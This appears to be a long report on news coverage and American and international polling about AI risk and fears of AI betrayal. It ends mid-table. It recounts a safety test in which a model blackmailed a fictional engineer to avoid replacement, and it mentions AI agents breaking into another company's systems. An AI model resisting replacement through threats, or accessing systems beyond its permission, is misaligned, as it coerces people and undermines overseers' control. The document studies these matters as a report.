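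More recent studies use language models in place of paid readers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks, a category that included loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles, and societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent. These are shares of articles that reported some harm, so the share of all AI coverage would be lower. The model's labels matched those of human coders only moderately, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study therefore reported only the six of its twelve categories, including existential risks, in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases that the human coders found.

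*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, using a different list of risks. Its labels agreed much better with human coding, with a score of 0.90. In the United States, 20 per cent of the articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That figure includes coverage of both error and betrayal, because the category covers everything from a chatbot whose safeguards break easily to a machine that exterminates humanity. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe.

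Fear of betrayal also appears in their results under misuse, so a search for rebellion would miss it. Right-leaning outlets reported that the government might "make AI woke", while left-leaning ones warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media". In both cases the worry is that a system people use for information secretly works for their political opponents, much as the hotel assistant works for the hotel. The category covering over-reliance and loss of human agency, the risks closest to everyday chatbot use, received the least attention, at 9.3 per cent of articles.

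The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed both the amount and the tone of news coverage of AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers used a program to label the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning, a theft or an attack. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

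That measure would also count a sentence about AI catching thieves as danger-related, so two of the researchers' annotators read 400 of the sentences it had counted. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Fraud and similar abuses accounted for much of the increase. Vague threats, with no indication of what AI might do or to whom, also roughly doubled.

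### Machines that "say" and "think"

If betrayal requires motives, as Ryan and others argue, then journalists' choice of verbs matters, because reading that an AI "decided" or "lied" makes it easier to think of the AI as something that could be disloyal.

*AnthroScore* (2024) measures this kind of wording automatically. It hides the system's name in a sentence and has a language model estimate whether a human pronoun such as "she" or a non-human one such as "it" would fit the gap better. By this measure, news headlines made systems sound more human than research abstracts did. The difference remained when only papers cited in the news articles were compared, so journalists' choice of research doesn't fully explain it.

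Human-like wording does not dominate the news, however. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and finds that language attributing a mind to AI varied more between outlets than between regions. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences casting AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22 per cent of the sentences they studied before ChatGPT's launch to 2.33 per cent afterwards. The number of such sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage grew so much, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have met many more of them.

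These counts depend heavily on the annotator. When the two annotators sorted such sentences by how strongly they humanised AI, they agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The computer scientist tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw descriptions of a machine with a mind. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from a single cliché, in which an image generator shows what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Few readers are likely to have taken this to mean that the software had opinions or loyalties.

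### One headline and its source

In May 2025 the technology site TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article reported on the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which Anthropic, the model's developer, described its safety tests. The table covers the main statements in the system card's passage on blackmail, in order.

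| System card | Headline |
|---|---|
| Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. | No mention of fiction |
| They gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. | "Engineers try to take it offline" |
| They told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. | No mention |
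| It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. | "Turns to blackmail" |
| It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values. | No rate |
| It strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. | No mention |
| The testers had designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. | No mention |

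The headline was right about the blackmail but misleading about the engineers. Nobody had tried to take the model offline, and the engineer and his affair existed only in emails that the testers had written. "Turns to" also suggests that a system had been behaving well and then changed, when the testers had set out to discover what the model would do with no better option. But the headline also made the result sound milder than it was by leaving out the blackmail rate of 84 per cent, which is high even for a contrived test. The article itself supplied most of the missing facts.

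The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio have warned that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people who build and use them, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes. Here the story left out the testers. But the model did produce the threats, and accounting for the testers' role does not change that.

### Who gets quoted

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who speaks in newspaper articles about AI. Their coders read 1,588 articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, published between November 2020 and November 2022, and recorded who put forward each interpretation of the technology. The researchers also used software to identify the people and organisations in the articles. The two methods gave very different results.

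| Speaker | Share by hand | Share by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software counted politicians whenever they were the subject of a sentence, even if they weren't giving a view on AI. It also missed many journalists, who rarely name themselves when they interpret events. The hand count is clearly more reliable, and the size of the gap is a good reason to be cautious about any automated count of who is speaking.

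Industry has been more prominent in some newspapers than these averages suggest. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The article does not give its sample size and covers only three months. Barakat also noticed that reporters called industry figures "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

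### Are the warnings advertising?

Companies supply many of these voices, and some warn that their own products are dangerous. Critics have suggested several motives. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in 2023 that a company that says its technology might end the world is also telling business customers how powerful that technology is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) records the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's accusation that people who invest heavily in AI companies use talk of an existential threat to divert attention from other matters. Some critics also suspect large companies of wanting safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

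These accusations are plausible, because companies benefit from seeming powerful, but people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, is an academic. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter that mentioned loss of control and asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result.

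The fear is also older than the AI industry, so AI companies could not have planted the early stories about it. In the early days of computing, according to Oxford University Press (2018), British newspapers were already writing about humans as "victims of their own brain products", and one described an early computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

Content analyses give little support to the simplest version of the charge that companies use fear to sell AI, at least for the years before ChatGPT. If the charge were true, articles that relied on companies should have been gloomier. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three leading American newspapers in *Disappointment or hype?* and found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Zai and colleagues counted by hand and found that business figures and politicians were among the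 most euphoric speakers, while campaigners, citizens and other members of civil society made relatively more of the apocalyptic claims. Companies may have changed their approach since then, and neither study was designed to look for warnings used as promotion.

So companies did not invent the fear, though they may still exaggerate it when it suits them. The fear could also be unjustified even though independent researchers share it, because people with no financial interest can be wrong, and former employees may have absorbed the assumptions of the companies they left. Promotion seems a weak motive for publishing the blackmail test. The result is unlikely to appeal to a business deciding whether to give an assistant access to its email, although publishing it might help Anthropic look honest.

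João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, even when their reporting was critical. An article comparing AI with nuclear weapons could make it seem inevitable as easily as an enthusiastic article could, if neither suggests that people might refuse the technology.

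### Published is not the same as believed

Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion because no pollster had asked the same questions over thirty years. To check whether their result held elsewhere, they trained a classifier to find talk of losing control in Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and saw a similar trend. But Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and some were probably discussing the same news stories, so the two trends are not independent evidence.

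Even a perfect match between what is published and what the public fears would not show which influenced the other. Newspapers may make readers afraid, or editors may print frightening stories because their readers are already afraid. A prominent event such as the launch of ChatGPT could also affect both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) states that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing AI as human-like. This claim is reasonable, but it would take experiments on readers to establish it.

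The amount of coverage is also a poor guide to how many people are worried. Existential risks appeared in about 7 per cent of the harm-related articles in *Global Perspectives*, yet a large majority in the Associated Press and NORC poll thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control, though the two figures measure different things in different years. One film seen decades ago may also be enough to give a person an image of a machine that turns on its makers. Theusch, for example, brought up *The Terminator*.

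## What opinion polls find

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent chose people using AI and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Another 12 per cent had no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

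Misuse worried more people than misalignment, by about three to two. Neither answer quite describes the hotel assistant that earns commission. A respondent thinking of that kind of case would probably have chosen misuse, because people at a company are behind it, but she might also have thought a damp room too minor to count as "harm to humanity".

The 52 per cent may also worry about agents, since they could give only one answer. A week earlier, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov had asked 2,051 adults about both worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so many people hold both fears. The two pollsters asked in different ways and found the same order, which makes it more believable.

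### Fear for human survival

Quinnipiac also found that 73 per cent of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Other pollsters have found far fewer people with what sounds like the same fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First asked about this fear for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), Verasight asked about domination, not extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)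 gives the sample and method for the Associated Press and NORC poll on human control.

| Poll and dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, random-sample panel | Importance of the government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
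| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults, panel with mixed recruitment | Concern about "AI dominating humans" | 21% extremely, 20% very, 28% somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published October 2026 | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
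| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Quinnipiac's respondents could say they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival without thinking it likely. The last three polls in the table asked people to judge the size of the risk, and their results are much closer together. About 27 per cent think extinction likely, 33 per cent call the risk high, and 37 per cent call it significant or almost certain. About a third of Americans seem to regard human extinction as a serious prospect, and about as many again are uneasy about it but rate the risk lower.

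The Politico figure that most headlines used, "two-thirds", includes the 26 per cent of respondents who saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" in its title overstates the concern of those who chose "moderate".

Verasight reports that 69 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans. However, its scale had three grades of concern and only one other grade, "not at all", whereas Quinnipiac's had two grades on each side. Without the people who were only somewhat concerned, Verasight's figure drops to 41 per cent. "Dominating" is also vaguer than "extinction", and some respondents may have thought of people's dependence on their phones.

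The AP-NORC question is the least direct measure of fear because it concerns the government's priorities. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect the country's workers. People who rate priorities one at a time can call all of them important.

### What the wording changes

In March 2026, Quinnipiac found 80 per cent of adults very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). About two weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the feelings on a list that described their reaction to advances in AI, and 47 per cent selected "concerned". The 33-point gap is more likely to reflect the question formats than a change in opinion. People given a scale have to say how concerned they are, and "somewhat" is an easy answer, whereas people given a list can skip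 "concerned" if another word suits them better. In the YouGov poll, 54 per cent selected "cautious".

Offering a middle option also makes a large difference. In September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent thought it would do more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also let respondents answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that answer, while 39 per cent chose more harm and 9 per cent chose more good. Quinnipiac's share for harm was 14 points higher than Gallup's, but its share for good was 25 points higher. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about AI generally and Quinnipiac about daily life. It suggests that people in the middle lean towards the benefits when they have to choose, and that finding a majority who expect harm depends partly on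 leaving out the middle option.

Responses also depend on what safety is weighed against. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14 per cent said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). A few days earlier, Reuters and Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults online to choose between safety and the United States staying ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. Mentioning foreign rivals may have reduced support for safety, though differences between the two samples could account for part of the gap.

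In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, such as "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of those surveyed, 63 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure. The wording strongly encourages a yes, so 63 per cent is if anything rather low. The question lists frightening examples, and it asks only whether AI "could be used" dangerously, which is also true of ordinary tools such as kitchen knives.

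The Demand Progress question also combines two of the fears that Quinnipiac separated. A person who builds a weapon with AI is misusing it, but blackmail of users could be done by a criminal or by the system itself, as happened in Anthropic's test. A "yes" doesn't show which fear a respondent had in mind.

### A common worry that few people put first

Most people who think extinction likely do not treat it as a pressing political issue. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, while 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Jain's title describes these voters as not caring, which overstates his figures. A voter who can name only two issues has to weigh AI against all her other concerns, such as food prices, and she may also doubt that voting would help. In the AP-NORC poll, according to Pointer, 39 per cent trusted neither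 party to handle AI, while 23 per cent favoured the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

Fewer people mention control of AI when pollsters don't raise it first. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked to give their main reason in their own words, 17 per cent of that group, or about one adult in ten, wrote about people's ability to control AI. In a later AP-NORC survey, eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was very or extremely important. The surveys are more than a year apart, but the difference is far too large for the passage of time to explain. Many people evidently share the worry when a pollster names it, even if it isn't the first thing they think of when asked about AI.

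Chapman University, in California, asks Americans every year about their fears and ranks the results. In its spring 2026 survey, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, as Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. The other AI fears that Marketplace mentions from the top 25 concern the environment, jobs and personal relationships, and none of them involves an AI system betraying its user. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do year after year, so the most widespread fear in the survey was of betrayal by people.

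### Society and oneself

The ABC poll shows more clearly than most that Americans worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In it, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, while 50 per cent said it was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad. At least some people must think AI harms the country but doesn't harm them, or even helps them.

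Quinnipiac's respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 53 per cent expecting more harm than good. They were predicting what AI will do, while the ABC respondents were judging what it is like now, so people who find a chatbot useful today may well expect it to harm them later.

Two of the risks in the ABC poll are closer to the everyday experience of relying on AI. Of those polled, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. They could have been thinking of incidents like the summer's, or equally of criminals who use AI to break in. The poll also found that 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is a fear of depending too heavily on AI, and it would be justified even if every system were loyal.

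Concern about privacy may be the best available proxy for the fear that an assistant secretly serves someone else. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a randomly recruited American panel. In June and July, 69 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and only 6 per cent expected a positive one. Together, the two surveys covered thirteen areas of life, from medical research to the creative arts, and none had a worse balance of negative to positive answers. The proxy is imperfect because hackers threaten privacy too, but it does cover the fear that a company will pass on what people type into its assistant.

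Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Nearly three-quarters were still willing to let AI help at least a little with day-to-day tasks.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Three per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent chose the human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. The 14 per cent show algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does at least as well. The 81 per cent may distrust the AI, or they may want a second opinion, as many patients do after seeing a human doctor.

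### Trust in the companies

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent had a lot. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted them a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

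Very few of these people can have lost their trust because of the summer's incidents. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. When ChatGPT was less than a year old, 82 per cent already didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. This figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones, since plenty of people would say the same about banks or chemical firms.

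Distrust of a company's leaders can also mean several things. A respondent might expect them to cheat her, to lose control of what they are building, or to lobby for lower taxes. Only the first is a fear of betrayal in the sense that matters to the traveller. Respondents who answered "none at all" have no trust to betray, so strictly speaking, their fear is on behalf of other people.

Many Americans who distrust AI executives still think their warnings are sincere. In the Politico poll, about half said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent agreed with critics who see the warnings as marketing. This makes sense if people treat such a warning as an admission, since they have less reason to doubt a manufacturer who calls his own product dangerous.

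About 21 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that they had used AI, or planned to, for information about a candidate or a ballot issue, Pointer reports, and 12 per cent said they would use it for information on how to vote. These figures are low for tools that so many people use every day. Voters may not trust a chatbot to be impartial, or they may be content with the sources they already have, but the question didn't cover their reasons.

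### Before and after the summer of 2026

In March, 55 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good. When Quinnipiac asked the same question in September, the share was 53 per cent. This is the most direct comparison between polls from before July and polls from September. The September figure should have been higher if reports of agents breaking into other people's systems had frightened the public.

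A change of two points could easily be due to chance. For an answer that about half of people give, the usual 95 per cent margin of error in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or 2.8 percentage points for 1,202 people. The published margin was 3.5 because pollsters give some respondents more weight to make up for groups that are hard to reach, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. For the March poll of 1,397 adults, *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust, new poll finds* gives a margin of 3.3 points. Each poll has its own error, so the margin for the difference between them is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or 4.8 points. The real change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3.

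Pollsters do not all calculate the margin of error in the same way. The Politico poll and a May poll by CBS News (2026) each had 2,064 respondents, but their published margins were 2.2 and 2.7 points respectively. The simple formula, which makes no allowance for weighting, gives the smaller margin. No version of the margin covers errors caused by question wording, which can be ten times as large, as with the March figures of 80 and 47 per cent.

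The table compares four series. The margins for Reuters/Ipsos and Pew are estimates based on the assumption that each pollster's earlier and later samples were of similar quality.

| Series | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | 4.8 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | About 4.2 |
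| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2 | About 2.3 |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US over ten years | 41.9%, February–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 | −2.4 | 4.8 |

None of these changes is larger than its margin of error, and three of the four series are badly timed to show the effect of the July breach. Reuters and Ipsos ran their August poll after OpenAI had acknowledged the breach, so the three-point rise to 39 per cent is at best a response to September's news, which included an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and calls from AI companies for a slowdown. The rise is slightly more notable because 39 per cent was the highest share since they began asking in March. Pew Research Center's latest round, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), ended on 28 June, before the breach. Annenberg's ended on 19 July, probably too early for the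 news to have had much effect on answers.

Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both surveys, and their view of AI's overall impact stayed the same over those four months. They did change their minds about data centres, with opposition to new ones in their own area rising from 49 to 61 per cent.

Views on the speed of AI development are about as steady. In February, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May, so the gap between pollsters was wider than the change from February to September.

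The larger shifts came earlier, and chatbots seem to have shaped opinion more than rogue agents have. Quinnipiac's 55 per cent in March was up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, though it had been 40 per cent in 2023. The share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, to 52 per cent the following summer, and has hardly changed since.

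That doesn't quite settle whether the incidents made people more afraid of betrayal. All four series concern AI in general, and someone who became afraid of the agents after reading about them could still expect the same balance of harm and good from AI in their own life. A better test would be to ask the same people Quinnipiac's question about autonomous agents before and after an incident.

### Age, party and use

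Young adults are the age group most pessimistic about AI in several of these polls. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024. Their trust in businesses' use of AI also fell by ten points in a year, to 20 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 70 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over.

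A YouGov poll in late May appears to show the opposite, with adults under 45 more likely than older adults to say that AI was moving at about the right pace (28 to 18 per cent). The age cut-off may explain this, because YouGov grouped people in their thirties and early forties with those in their twenties. In Annenberg's data, people aged 30 to 49 use AI the most, with 46 per cent using it many times a month or almost every day.

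People who use AI often are less worried about it. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. The survey included only 253 non-users, so the margin of error for that group is about 8 points, but the 25-point gap between them and heavy users is too large to be a fluke. Chapman's survey showed the same pattern. David Brancaccio, who reported on Chapman's survey for Marketplace, couldn't tell whether using AI leads people to trust it or whether people who are already enthusiastic about AI are the ones who use it.

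Adults under 30 use AI more than those over 65 do, but they are more negative about it, which suggests that familiarity alone isn't enough to reassure people. If using AI does reassure people, something about being young outweighs that effect, perhaps the prospect of competing with the technology for an entire career.

Expectations about privacy hardly varied with how much Annenberg's respondents used AI. The share who expected AI to harm privacy and data security was 68 per cent among non-users and 69 per cent among both light and heavy users. Heavy users seem to have decided that AI is worth using even though most expect this harm, which suggests that many of them rely on these systems without trusting them.

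Views of the risk differ by party, but not at every level of concern. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of each candidate's voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and that the two groups differed in how many called the risk significant, at 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters.

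Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on AI during 2026. In late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed warnings about AI and calls to regulate it, which could have led some of his supporters to stop worrying. But the figures come from different pollsters, and CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship or age. If one pollster had asked about speed throughout the year, the results would be much better evidence of a split.

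### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent were more excited. The United States and Italy had the highest shares of adults who were more concerned, at about half, while South Korea had only 16 per cent.

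For *Scary Robots*, published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears about AI. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one. Even some of the hopes, such as AI that gives its owners power over others, caused more concern than excitement. Many respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed, because they thought companies and governments held the power or that technology takes its own course.

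People who answer these questions may have different ideas of what AI is. When Cave and his colleagues asked respondents in the same survey to say what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Far more people have used AI since then, so the confusion has probably shrunk, but people who said they were worried in 2019 may often have been thinking of robots.

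Trust also varies with a country's wealth. University of Melbourne researchers, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. They found that 39 per cent of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57 per cent in emerging economies. People in poorer countries may see more to gain from a cheap medical or legal adviser where human ones are scarce. They may also have heard less about what can go wrong, or take "trust" to mean only believing that the system works. Translation also makes countries harder to compare, because a word for "concerned" that is mild in one language can be alarming in another. Translation is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between the United States and South Korea, but it could explain a difference of a few points.

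## How people describe AI in their own words

Unlike most polls, open-ended questions can show whether someone who fears AI is picturing a killer robot or a dishonest salesman. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly a thousand Americans each month to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". One respondent compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but "may suddenly bite", though most answers were much milder.

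### Tools, genies and a tame wolf

Cheng and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between May 2023 and August 2024. They lost four of those sixteen months to technical problems. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and told participants that their thinking mattered more than accuracy. They removed 276 answers that looked like ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790. A program sorted these into 50 groups by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20. The table shows nine of the 20.

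| Metaphor | Share of answers | One answer, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A clever calculator that still needs the right input |
| Brain | 10% | A human brain without the distractions or emotions |
| Search engine | 9% | Google pretending to be a person |
| Assistant | 8% | A fairly good assistant who usually gets things right |
| Robot | 8% | A human-like robot from science fiction, such as the Terminator |
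| Genie | 4% | A genie that can do good and bad things |
| Animal | 2% | A tame wolf, which is impressive but could be dangerous |
| God | 1% | A god that knows everything |
| Thief | 0.5% | A thief who passes off other people's writing and drawings as its own |

Not all of the 8 per cent who mentioned robots meant killer robots. One respondent described a robot that "tries to think" and has no feelings, and the published percentages don't separate robots like this from ones like the Terminator. The 57 people who called AI a thief came closer to accusing it of betrayal, but the victims in the published examples are artists, writers and workers who never relied on the AI, so the theft wasn't a betrayal.

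Fear could still be common despite these low shares. The question was about how AI works, and someone who thinks it works like a search engine can still expect it to end civilisation.

To score how human each answer made AI sound, the researchers adapted AnthroScore, which compares the probabilities (P) that a language model gives to human and non-human pronouns:

score = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

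For "AI is a teacher", the model compares "he is a teacher" and "she is a teacher" with "it is a teacher". If "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.6 and "it" had 0.2, the ratio would be 3. Its logarithm is above zero, so the answer would count as human-like.

By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34 per cent over the period. A program also scored each answer for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of words, such as those for kindness or skill. Warmth rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends, assistants and robots, and less often to computers and search engines.

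The scores are unreliable for individual answers. "Shoddy thief" was scored as warm, and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold. Such errors matter less in a trend, as long as they are equally common throughout. But "assistant" counts as human-like because assistants are usually people, and respondents who used the word may have meant only that AI does chores. The rise in human-likeness scores shows that people chose more human words, but it is weaker evidence that they thought AI had a mind.

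Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI. Those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. People who described it as a friend, teacher, assistant or library also trusted it more, apparently because those metaphors scored as warm and competent. Frequency of AI use, age, sex and ethnicity together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21 per cent, which left most of the variation unexplained. The results do not show that metaphors affect trust, since someone who already distrusts AI may choose "thief" for that reason.

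Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, but trusted it less. Older people also used more of these metaphors than younger people, but trusted AI more, so seeing AI as human-like doesn't seem to affect everyone's trust in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues do not appear to have published any later waves. Their data end almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the data can't show whether more people now compare AI to a dog that bites.

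### Obedient, but to whom?

In a later University of Wisconsin–Madison study, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. Respondents could only rate statements, but several statements concern what generative AI systems can do by themselves. The table combines the three levels of agreement and the three levels of disagreement.

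| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
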